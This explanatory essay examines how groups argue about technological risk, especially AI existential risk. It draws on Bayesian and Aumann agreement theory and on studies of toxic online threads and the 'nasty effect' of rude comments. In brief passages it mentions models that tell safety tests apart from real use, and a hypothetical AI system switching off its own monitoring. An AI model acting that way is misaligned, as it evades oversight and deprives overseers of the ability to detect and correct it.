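# Online Argument and Collective Reasoning about Technological Risk: What Threads Do, and Whether Structured Debate Does Better on AI

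## What it takes for a group to reason well about a technological risk

Collective reasoning about technological risk is how a group works out how dangerous a technology is and what to do about it. The group can be a team of engineers just before a launch or a country's electorate. Nuclear power and particle colliders both prompted such arguments. The most prominent one now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), particularly whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

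Most people who join that argument do so in threads, which are public online discussions where posts reply to earlier posts, usually in front of silent readers. Threads are commonly believed to make people reason badly, and some researchers and enthusiasts have tried to do better with formats that have rules. In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on precisely worded events and the organisers score them against what happens. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on a joint project after agreeing how to test or explain their disagreement. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people before and after they are briefed, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. In double crux, two people look for one question whose answer would change both their minds. Whether threads do make people reason badly, and whether any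 of these formats does better, are empirical questions.

### Why these risks are hard to argue about

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He noted that if management were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

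There can be no record of repeated existential catastrophes to learn from, because nobody would survive the first. Long horizons add to the problem, since a forecast for the year 2100 will be resolved too late to teach the forecaster anything. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to the end of the century. Domain experts, who have specialist knowledge of the risk, may have no scored forecasts at all. An argument about the risk therefore easily turns into an argument about whom to believe.

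With AI, outsiders have to rely on specialists without knowing which ones to trust. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price contrasted this with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against that launch had designed the system they predicted would fail, and NASA had procedures for weighing their advice, though it used them badly that day. On AI, Price observed, major figures stood on both sides and no institution yet had the job of judging between them.

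Direct evidence exists, but it arrives slowly and some of it stays hidden. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Models also increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues found that expert opinion on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, ranged from "implausible" to likely enough to deserve attention. They traced the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

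Very small probabilities bring a difficulty of their own. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the chance of a hidden flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the risk from flaws alone is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions in biomedical journals that implied a rate between 0.1% and 1% if all journals were scrutinized equally, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People who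 argue over a tiny risk are therefore mostly arguing about how far to trust a piece of reasoning. The same correction makes almost no difference to an estimate of 10%.

### What good reasoning would deliver

A group that reasons well uses the evidence all its members hold. If one member has seen a worrying test result and another knows why that test is unreliable, both facts should affect everyone's view.

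Members of a group that reasons well also know what the others think, and why. People commonly fail at this in two ways. They attack a straw man, which is a distorted version of an opponent's position, or a weak man, which is a real but unrepresentative or poor argument from the other side, treated as if it were the best one. A weak man is harder to spot because somebody did make the argument. The usual remedy is faithful reformulation, restating an opponent's view in a form the opponent accepts before answering it. To "steel man" a view is to state it in its strongest form, which may not be the form its holder would choose. It also helps to know the other person's cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their mind about the main dispute.

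The group's forecasts should improve over time, and the only way to check is to write down probabilities for questions that resolve soon enough to score.

Finally, the group has to be able to decide while its members still disagree. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note that disagreement often survives thorough briefing and joint deliberation, and they model what happens if nobody has settled who may act. Several well-meaning actors each estimate whether a project would do good, and any one of them can go ahead alone. If the project is actually harmful by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the error in their estimates, a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the project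 goes ahead whenever the most optimistic actor thinks it would do good. AI companies judging separately whether a model is safe to release fit this pattern fairly well, though they also face commercial pressure.

### Four things that can converge

Convergence is a narrowing of disagreement, and the word tells a reader little until one says what has narrowed. Take two people, Nadia and Tom. Nadia puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. Tom puts it at 0.1%. (Worried and unworried forecasters in a real adversarial collaboration stood about this far apart.)

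Nadia and Tom converge in probabilities if their numbers come closer, say to 15% and 1%. They converge in reasons if they come to agree on what their dispute depends on. Both might accept that the central question is whether people can still correct AI systems that pursue plans for months at a time, while expecting different answers. They converge on policy if both come to support, for example, compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents, Nadia to guard against disaster and Tom to expose faulty software. They can also converge in their beliefs about what the other thinks. Nadia may have assumed that Tom had never looked at the technical work, and Tom that Nadia got her fears from films. They have converged in this sense if each can now state the other's view in words the other accepts, even if neither number has moved.

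Each kind can occur without the others. Price's argument, for example, gives people a way to agree on policy without agreeing on the probabilities. Price argues that the bar for taking a catastrophic risk seriously should be very low, because wrongly ignoring such a risk does far more harm than wrongly investigating one. As a rough upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate for commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Tom's 0.1% is ten thousand times higher than that. Tom could keep his number and still agree with Nadia that the danger deserves public money, though he need not agree to anything expensive. A familiar objection is that if tiny chances of enormous harm count for so much, we would have to forbid almost everything. Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks those claims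 are badly mistaken.

A group can also converge on a false answer. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered: how probable is it that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? (Including disempowerment makes this event somewhat broader than extinction or collapse.) The median model answered 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did, but that is not a reason to trust them more. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo human writing, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts,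 forecasters or the like. Agreement is evidence to the extent that people reached their answers separately, so many models repeating the same poll would add little to it.

A discussion can succeed even if the participants still disagree at the end. Nadia and Tom might keep their original views but find the one question that divides them, and everyone listening would be better informed.

### How much evidence lies between 25% and 0.1%

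Percentages hide the distance between Nadia and Tom, and odds show it. A probability of 25% is odds of 1:3, one chance for against three chances against. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1:999. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not).

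To move Tom from 1:999 to 1:3, the ratio in brackets has to be 999 ÷ 3, or 333. He would need to see evidence 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Evidence twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, which is respectable by everyday standards, would move him only from 0.1% to 0.2%. He would need more than eight independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach Nadia's estimate. If both moved equally far in odds, each by a factor of about 18, they would meet near 1.8%, far below the simple average of 12.5%.

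Few things posted in a thread are evidence that strong, and Nadia and Tom will often disagree about how strong a given item is. Suppose a company reports that one of its AI systems switched off its own monitoring. Nadia thinks such an event is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By her ratio, Tom should raise his probability of catastrophe to about 0.5%. Tom expects accidents like this in any world where companies ship software in a hurry, so his ratio is close to 1 and his probability barely changes. They have each applied the rule correctly to the same report.

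### Aumann's theorem

A well-known result in game theory suggests that Nadia and Tom should not be in this position. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, revise it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, then those probabilities are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

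The reason is that an honest number is itself evidence. If Tom is certain that Nadia started from the same prior and reasons correctly, her 25% can only mean that she has seen something he has not. He revises his figure and announces it, she learns from his revision, and the exchange continues until they agree. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows how much this differs from ordinary conversation. Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks 90%. A friend might hope that Bob would move to 10% or 15% out of politeness. Under Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect his next figure to be 90% on average, though it may be a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows.

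People plainly do not talk like this, so they must be breaking one of the conditions. They may lack common knowledge. A worked example in the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) shows that two people can both know that they disagree without the disagreement being common knowledge, and then the theorem does not apply. Aaronson suspected that agreement would also take too long, but he proved that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement does not grow with the amount the two people know. It depends on how close they want to get and how sure they want to be of getting there.

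That leaves the priors as a likely main cause of disagreement. Cowen and Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, attribute typical disagreement partly to each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others, a habit people disapprove of in others. Even a common prior does not guarantee agreement. Aumann's proof also assumes it is common knowledge what that prior is and that everyone updates on it properly. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, constructs cases in which weakening any one of these assumptions allows disagreement.

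During jury selection for the O.J. Simpson murder trial, surveys found that 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty. By the end of closing arguments, in a trial that much of the United States followed closely, the figures were 70% and 12%. The long public presentation of evidence had widened the gap from 44 points to 58. After the verdict, when each group had seen the other's reaction to it, the gap was still 48 points. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz 2009) uses the case to motivate a model in which people start from different priors and truthfully announce their beliefs in repeated rounds. When people can't see one another's priors and the priors are unrelated, listeners can't separate the evidence behind an announcement from the speaker's starting assumptions. If a fixed amount of information is spread over a large enough group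 of this kind, people learn little from one another and end up about as far apart as their priors were. If they can see one another's priors, the evidence gets through, although some disagreement remains.

### What is particular about a thread

Sethi and Yildiz's model comes close to describing a comment section, where most participants are strangers. Nadia's colleagues know she is a pessimist and can adjust her 25% accordingly, but a stranger can't, and may attribute the number to temperament or tribal loyalty. Strangers also bring in new facts, while friends have already shared theirs with each other, so the overall effect of strangers on a discussion could be good or bad.

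Replies in online threads are short. Aaronson showed that messages of two bits each would be enough for Aumann's ideal reasoners, who share the same priors, to reach approximate agreement. But when people have different priors, the reasons behind a number matter more than the number, and explaining them takes more space.

Online arguments take place in front of an audience. Aaronson mentions that one way people escape Aumann's conclusion may be by defending opinions for sport, as high-school debaters do. A person who concedes a point in front of hundreds of readers loses face in a way that a person conceding over lunch does not. But someone who expects readers to check a claim may also take more care over it.

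A reader's vote on a post is ambiguous, since it can mean "true", "well put" or "my side". Many platforms rank posts by engagement (how many reactions they draw). If provocative posts draw more reactions, Tom will see the most provocative worriers first, and he may come away with a weak man of Nadia's position even though nobody set out to mislead him.

Complaints about threads are mostly about tone, and several terms for it are easy to confuse. Incivility is rude or disrespectful language. Researchers call a post toxic when a classifier or human rater scores it as likely to drive people out of a discussion. Escalation is a rise in hostility over an exchange, and derailment is the point at which a civil exchange turns into personal attack. Threads can be informative or useless whatever their tone, so measuring tone does not settle how well the participants reason.

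Threads also lack an agreed question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates of AI "doom" that run from effectively zero to 99.9%. It notes that many of the people quoted give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. So two people who quote different figures may not disagree.

A thread also has no end point. Aumann's reasoners stop when neither has anything left to revise and both know it. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias raises the question of how often real conversations reach a stage where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking. People leave a thread at different times, generally without stating a final view, so a later reader can see who wrote last but not whether anyone changed their mind.

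## How discussions turn hostile: measurements of real threads

Most researchers who study hostile threads collect thousands or millions of comments, have people or software label the rude ones, and look for what hostile exchanges have in common. This method can show how common hostility is and where it occurs, but it can't establish the cause.

### Warning signs in the first two comments

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes about an article on its discussion page, called a talk page. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the opening of a polite talk-page conversation contains signs that one participant will later insult the other.

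The researchers started from roughly 50 million conversations. They used Perspective API, a Google classifier that scores each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1, to find candidates that began politely and later turned hostile. Three paid annotators then read each candidate, and the researchers kept only the 14% that all three judged to end in a personal attack. They paired each of these with a conversation on the same talk page that stayed civil, as close in time as they could find. Some subjects, such as religion, attract both blunt language and insults, so without this pairing a model could learn which subjects are touchy and nothing about how people talk. The final set had 1,270 conversations from 582 talk pages, and half of the conversations derailed.

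Conversations that later derailed were more likely to open with a direct question ("Why's there no mention of it?") or a sentence starting with "you". Conversations that stayed civil more often opened with thanks, a greeting, a hedge such as "I don't think", or a proposal to share the work. When the person who later attacked had opened the conversation, the other person's first reply also contained more "you" than replies in civil conversations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the replier was pushing back and perhaps making matters worse.

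The cues were weak, though. A model that used them on only the first comment and reply identified the conversation that would derail in 61.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding Perspective's scores raised this to 64.9%. Human volunteers, who judged 100 pairs by majority vote, got 72% right. A model using only the participants' edit counts and whether they were anonymous scored 51.2%, barely better than guessing. The cues may not cause the hostility, either. An editor who is already irritated asks blunter questions, so teaching that editor to hedge might only delay the insult. Zhang and colleagues accept that their analysis is correlational and that finding the causes would take randomised experiments.

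Later work moved to r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, gathered 19,578 conversations from it, the latest from 2022. They counted a conversation as derailed if it ended in a comment that moderators removed for rudeness. They tested thirteen models that read each conversation one comment at a time and could predict derailment at any point. The best model was right 71% of the time, and its correct warnings came about four comments before the derailment on average. It wrongly predicted derailment in 34% of the conversations that stayed civil.

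Half the conversations in this collection derail, which is surely far more than in everyday use. If 5 threads in 100 derailed, the best model would catch about 4 of them and raise false alarms on about 32 of the other 95, so roughly one alarm in ten would be right. That is a problem for the researchers who have built a warning tool on such forecasts.

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers play the forecasting task as a game on 84 of the r/ChangeMyView conversations, revealing one comment at a time. By the second round the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model, but they raised false alarms on only 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2%. After 61% of the model's alarms, tension fell with the next comment. The volunteers tended to wait at such moments, and tension fell immediately after only 24% of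 their alarms.

"Tension" here is the model's own estimate of the risk of derailment, which complicates the comparison. An alarm goes off when that estimate is unusually high, and unusually high estimates tend to fall afterward through noise alone. Still, conversations that set off false alarms by definition never ended in an attack, so many heated moments in threads do pass.

### Strangers, pile-ons and long threads

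The Wikipedia conversations were mostly short exchanges between people working on the same article, whereas any stranger could join a conversation on Twitter. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, collected 1.18 million conversations (58.5 million tweets) that each began with a tweet by or mentioning one of five American news outlets or one of 1,430 candidates around the 2018 US midterm elections. They treated each conversation as a tree, with the first tweet at the root and every reply branching off the tweet it answers.

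In the news conversations, toxic tweets drew toxic replies 30% of the time, compared with 18% for other tweets. In the election conversations, the figures were 27% and 16%. Toxic tweets may provoke toxic replies, but a provocative subject could also produce both.

Strangers were toxic more often than acquaintances. After a non-toxic tweet in the news conversations, people with no follower link to its author replied toxically 18% of the time, compared with 12% for people who followed the author and were followed back. The rate also fell as the two had more contacts in common. Saveski and colleagues suggest that rudeness has worse social consequences in front of people one knows. Strangers would also learn little from one another in Sethi and Yildiz's model.

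Bigger, wider and deeper reply trees were more toxic. Among large trees of similar size, toxicity was lower where people replied back and forth than where most replied to the same tweet. More than half of the users posted nothing toxic. The toxic tweets came from a large number of people who were each toxic a little or a moderate amount of the time, so a platform could not have fixed the problem by banning a few offenders.

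The reliability of these percentages depends on the toxicity labels. Three workers labelled each of 3,000 tweets, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Saveski and colleagues then chose the classifier cut-off that best fit the majority labels, and the classifier matched those labels on 82% of the tweets held back for testing. People do not agree very well about what is toxic, and a better classifier would not resolve that disagreement.

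Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The comments date from 1989 to January 2023, and the oldest are from Usenet, a discussion network that predates the web. In 20 of the 25 collections, under 10% of comments were toxic. The share was 1% in Reddit's science discussions and 19% in news and politics on Voat, a site with little moderation. In discussions of climate change and vaccines, the topics closest to technological risk, the share ranged from 4% to 8%.

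Avalle and colleagues found that longer threads were more toxic in nearly every collection, but when they cut long threads into equal slices, the toxic share stayed roughly level from the first slice to the last. Probably the threads that run long are the heated ones, and are heated from early on. Their own explanation is controversy. On Facebook, Twitter and Gab, where they could infer some users' politics from the news outlets those users endorsed, longer threads contained a wider spread of left and right. Toxicity also rose during bursts of activity. These results don't contradict the Wikipedia findings, since the average can stay flat while some threads become more toxic and others less.

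Avalle and colleagues found that participation fell at about the same pace in toxic threads as in others, which fits poorly with the usual definition of toxicity as comments likely to make people leave. But they could count only people who posted, and they point out that toxicity may still put off readers who never join.

The toxicity levels in these studies are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and so do the cut-offs on Perspective's scale. Avalle and colleagues, using a cut-off of 0.6, found that 7% of comments on news on Twitter were toxic. Saveski's team, using 0.531, found that even non-toxic tweets drew toxic replies 18% of the time. Comparisons within one study, with one cut-off, are safer.

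*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 86 million tweets and 4 million Reddit comments that mention fact-checking or misinformation, from the periods around two US elections and the rise of the QAnon conspiracy theory. More replies were associated with less toxicity, especially on Reddit, which seems to contradict the finding about long threads. But the study scored each user's pooled text rather than whole threads, so both findings could be true. People with very few links to others in the discussion contributed more than their share of the toxicity.

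In *'Congratulations, morons'* (2025), Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo grouped Twitter users in the debates over Covid vaccination and the war in Ukraine into camps by whose posts they shared. The camps differed very little in toxicity. A random post from one camp was more toxic than a random post from the next most toxic camp between 50% and 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For at least two opposing camps, changes in toxicity were linked in time to the camps drifting apart, but the statistical test shows only that one trend helps predict the other, not that it causes it. The sample is also skewed towards heated users, because the researchers kept only those who repeatedly shared posts containing words such as "fascism" or "genocide".

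### The argument about AI on Reddit

Almost all of this material predates the public quarrel over generative AI, the software that produces text and images on request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied Wikipedia, measured that quarrel directly in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits (Reddit communities) between 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 15 June 2026. Twenty-one exist to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it, including r/antiai, r/DefendingAIArt and r/aiwars. The other four are large general forums: r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence (the forum's own spelling).

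The team dropped posts that had little or no text or were marked as deleted or removed, which left about 336,000. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, using Perspective's definition of toxicity. Harsh criticism of an AI system or company counted as toxic only if it became rude or insulting. The team then tested ten automatic detectors against the hand labels and used the one that agreed best, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, to label the remaining posts.

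In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general forums. Weighting each subreddit equally gives 26.3% and 4.4%, so the gap does not come from one or two very large subreddits.

| Communities | Posts scored | Toxic posts | Whom or what the toxic posts mostly attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
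| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both camps, about equally |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The mixed communities, where the two camps meet, have the lowest rate of the three conflict groups, but individual subreddits vary so much within each group that the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

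The targets of toxic posts are more informative than the rates. In a general forum, a toxic post is usually an insult to a product or the company behind it. In a pro-AI community, it is usually an insult to people who object to AI, such as the post that called critics "clueless fools" for not knowing how much manual control goes into AI images. On the anti-AI side, attacks on AI's supporters come mainly from the three largest subreddits, while smaller ones attack AI systems themselves. In r/clankers, whose name is a slang insult for AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attack AI systems. A reader learns as little about opponents' views from an insult as from a distortion of their argument.

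The toxicity rate in the conflict communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024. Since then it has stayed between 26.7% and 35.2% in every month, although the communities have grown from 124 scored posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The 2023 figure is the least reliable because there were so few posts early on. Big news brought in more posts without changing the tone much. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, and a controversy followed over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Posts rose by 141%, but the monthly toxicity rate stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

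The largest gap in these figures is that Zhang and colleagues scored only the titles and text of opening posts, not the comments. The figures therefore describe how people start threads about AI, but not whether the replies were better or worse, or how often a thread that opened civilly turned hostile. The study also left out images, which matters in communities that argue largely about pictures. Excluding removed posts probably took out some of the worst material, since that is what moderators tend to remove.

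The detector makes mistakes, but the hand-labelled sample suggests they have little effect. People agreed with 73% of its toxic labels, and it found 79% of the posts that people called toxic. If those rates held throughout the conflict communities, the true figure there would be nearer 28% than 30%. The gap between the two kinds of community also remained when Zhang and colleagues corrected for detector error and when they left out one community at a time.

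The subject matter of these subreddits is a more serious limit for readers interested in existential catastrophe. Five of the conflict subreddits have "art" or "artist" in their names, and they supply 37% of that group's scored posts. r/AIDangers, the only one named for danger, supplies about 2%. Many people in these communities are angry about image generators, copying and artists' livelihoods. Some of the argument about catastrophe presumably takes place on other sites or in r/singularity, which counts here as a general forum. The 30% toxicity rate therefore comes from a dispute that overlaps only partly with the argument about whether AI could end in disaster, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate for debates about AI risk.

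### Hostile people or a hostile medium

A community that exists to fight will attract people who enjoy fighting. If that explains most of the difference between 30.0% and 4.4%, thread format may do little harm by itself, and moving the same people into another format might change little. A better format could help much more if threads make ordinary people hostile.

Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested the popular idea that people behave worse online because human psychology is suited to face-to-face conversation. They distinguished three ways this might work: the internet could change how people behave, attract more hostile people, or make hostility look more common than it is. They ran eight studies, using surveys and experiments, in the United States and Denmark, with 8,434 participants in total.

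They found no sign that the internet changes how people behave. In four surveys, people reported how often they had recently been offensive, threatening or out of control in political discussions, both online and in person. The two answers correlated at 0.80 to 0.89, so the people who were hostile online were mostly the same people who were hostile offline. Average reported hostility was the same in both settings or slightly lower online. Respondents might have wanted to look consistent, so in two of the surveys the researchers randomised which setting they asked about first and compared only the first answers. People still reported no more hostility online.

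People who said they would take large risks for status, such as wealth, fame or power, were more hostile than others, to about the same degree online and offline. The evidence that the internet attracts such people was mixed. In the first American survey, Bor and Petersen estimated that a person met in an online political discussion had a 59% chance of scoring above the median on this trait, against 52% for a person met face to face. The gap came from peaceable people staying out of online politics. Denmark had a similar gap, but a later American survey found almost none.

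Even so, people experienced online discussion as much nastier. American respondents rated the tone of face-to-face political talk 0.49 on a positivity scale from 0 to 1, and online talk 0.35. The most likely reason is that more people witness hostility online, because an argument in a thread stays visible to everyone who scrolls past. In Denmark, respondents reported seeing strangers insulted far more often online than offline (a difference of 0.21 on the scale), but being insulted themselves only slightly more often (about 0.04).

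These findings rely on self-reports, and people who bully others may not notice or admit it. The basic pattern has held up well, however. In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found in every country that people who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and that they scored higher on status-seeking. People in less democratic and less economically equal countries experienced more hostility online. Bor said in PsyPost's *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* that for people with a strong drive for status, "the internet is just another domain where they can be hostile."

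The Twitter data do not fit this account perfectly, because the toxic tweets came from a great many people rather than a small aggressive minority. This may be partly because surveys measure people's habits, while tweet logs also record their lapses. Someone who loses their temper once in fifty tweets would probably describe themselves as civil, but a few million such people can produce a lot of rude replies. The finding that strangers are ruder than acquaintances also suggests that circumstances have some effect.

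It is still unclear whether the AI communities mostly attract hostile people or make people hostile. The toxicity rate stayed flat during the rush of March 2025, which could mean that each wave of newcomers was as combative as the regulars or that newcomers quickly adopted the local norms. One test would be to follow the same accounts from r/aiwars into forums about cooking or football. If they are just as rude there, the conflict communities are mostly collecting hostile people, but if they are polite, something about the communities is bringing out the hostility.

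## What hostile comments do to readers' views of a technology

Most people who read a thread never post in it, so any harm from hostile comments may fall mostly on these silent readers. Experiments can measure that harm more cleanly than counts of toxic posts can. When researchers write the comments themselves and randomly assign who sees which version, they know the results don't just reflect hostile people seeking out hostile threads.

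### Rude comments under a post about silver

The best-known experiment of this kind is *The “Nasty Effect”* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014), which tested whether rude comments would push readers with different values further apart. Its subject was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. The researchers chose it because most Americans knew little about it, and they expected such people to rely on shortcuts, such as their religious values.

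A representative sample of the US population read a post on an invented blog about the risks and benefits of nanosilver, tiny silver particles that can kill bacteria but may also contaminate water. The comments below the post included some in favour of the technology and some wary of it. Half the readers saw civil comments and half saw rude ones that made the same points at the same length, according to *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories* (Brossard and Scheufele, 2013), a newspaper article by two of the researchers. One rude comment called anyone who couldn't see the benefits an idiot, and another called readers stupid if they forgot the risk to fish. Readers then rated the technology from 1 (benefits far outweigh the risks) to 5 (risks far outweigh the benefits).

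*Trolls win* (2013), a University of Wisconsin-Madison press release, gave the sample size as 2,338 people, while Brossard and Scheufele gave it as 1,183. The larger figure may be the whole survey and the smaller one the people in this comparison, but neither source explains the difference.

The team's first prediction was that rude comments would make the technology seem riskier to readers in general. That prediction failed. The paper, as quoted in the blog post *Polarizing comments*, "did not demonstrate a significant direct relationship" between rudeness and perceived risk. The team found an interaction instead, which means that the effect of one thing depends on another. These invented ratings show how that works:

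| Readers (equal numbers of each) | Average rating after civil comments | Average rating after rude comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2.8 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Sceptics | 3.2 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| Everyone | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The upper rows show that rudeness widens the gap between the two groups from 0.4 to 1.0, although the bottom row alone suggests that it has no effect. If rudeness raised perceived risk in general, both groups' ratings would go up and the gap could stay the same.

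The real shifts were smaller. The charts in *Polarizing comments* show that people with low support for nanotechnology gave an average risk rating of 3.25 after civil comments and 3.5 after rude ones. Supporters' average was 3.0 after civil comments and 2.85 after rude ones, so the gap between the groups grew from 0.25 to 0.65. Highly religious readers rated the risk at 3.14 after civil comments and 3.28 after rude ones.

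The largest of these shifts is a quarter of a point on a scale whose ends are four points apart. All the factors the team measured, including demographics, media use and rudeness, together explained 17% of the variation in ratings, so rudeness alone explained less than that. The team randomised only the tone of the comments, and supporters may differ from sceptics in education, age and much else, so the experiment can't show which trait makes people react differently. It also can't show whether rude comments pushed readers' views apart or civil ones kept them closer together, because both groups in the comparison saw comments.

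Still, the finding bears on how well people reason. Insults contain no information about silver in rivers, both versions made the same points, and both sides were rude, so tone should not have affected a careful reader's rating. To the extent that it did, readers made a real but small mistake.

### How the finding grew

The result sounded more dramatic when the team presented it at a scientific conference in February 2013. Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* (2013) quotes figures for the subset of readers who were already wary of nanotechnology. Among them, 46% saw high risks after polite comments and 52% after rude ones, while the share who saw low risks fell from 43% to 32%. The share who chose neither answer rose from about 11% to 16%, so part of the change was a shift towards the middle.

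Brossard and Scheufele's article described the polarisation correctly, but it also stated that a single personal attack was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater than they had previously thought. The team had looked for this general rise in perceived risk and not found it. The magazine *Popular Science* cited the article when it closed its comment sections that September. *Societal Implications* (2014), a summary from the team's research centre, lists that decision among the study's effects.

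Mother Jones (2013) offered an explanation based on motivated reasoning, the theory that people feel first and then look for thoughts to match. In this account, an insult makes readers defensive, and they hold more firmly to what they already believed. That may be right, but the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### Looking for the effect again

*Gibt es den “Nasty Effect”?* ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?", 2020), a research report from Zurich, repeated the experiment in German with 162 people and added nuclear power as a second technology. It found no nasty effect for nanotechnology, but it did find one for nuclear power that depended on people's prior attitudes.

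The sample was too small to settle much, with about 80 readers for each technology. If the researchers divided them by tone and then by support, as in the original, each group had about 20 people. If ratings typically vary by about a point, an interaction estimated from groups of that size has a standard error (the usual size of chance error) of roughly 0.45, which is larger than the 0.40 by which the gap grew in the American study. So the null result for nanotechnology is weak evidence against the original finding, and the positive result for nuclear power is weak evidence for it.

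The nuclear result fits what Scheufele told Mother Jones, that he expected comment wars to have more influence on subjects such as climate change, where readers have values at stake, than on nanotechnology. Anderson and colleagues had raised the opposite possibility in their paper, that familiarity with an issue might weaken the effect. The question matters for AI, which probably resembles nuclear power more than nanosilver by now, because many people already have firm opinions about it.

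Other experiments have tested how rudeness affects readers' attitudes towards people who disagree with them. Lück and Nardi (2019), in *Incivility in user comments on online news articles*, showed 427 people in Germany, three-quarters of them students, a balanced article on refugee policy. Below it were three comments, either civil or rude, that either supported or opposed the reader's own view. Readers of rude comments felt less open to opposing views than readers of civil ones (3.07 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale), but rudeness accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their answers. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that rude comments from the opposing side would do the most harm. Rudeness also had no clear effect on how sure readers felt of their own opinions.

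*The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pooled 35 experiments. On average, incivility lowered political trust by 0.19 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen the uncivil version would be less trusting than one who had seen the civil version about 55% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers found signs that studies with null results were less likely to be published. Incivility had almost no effect on whether people took part in politics.

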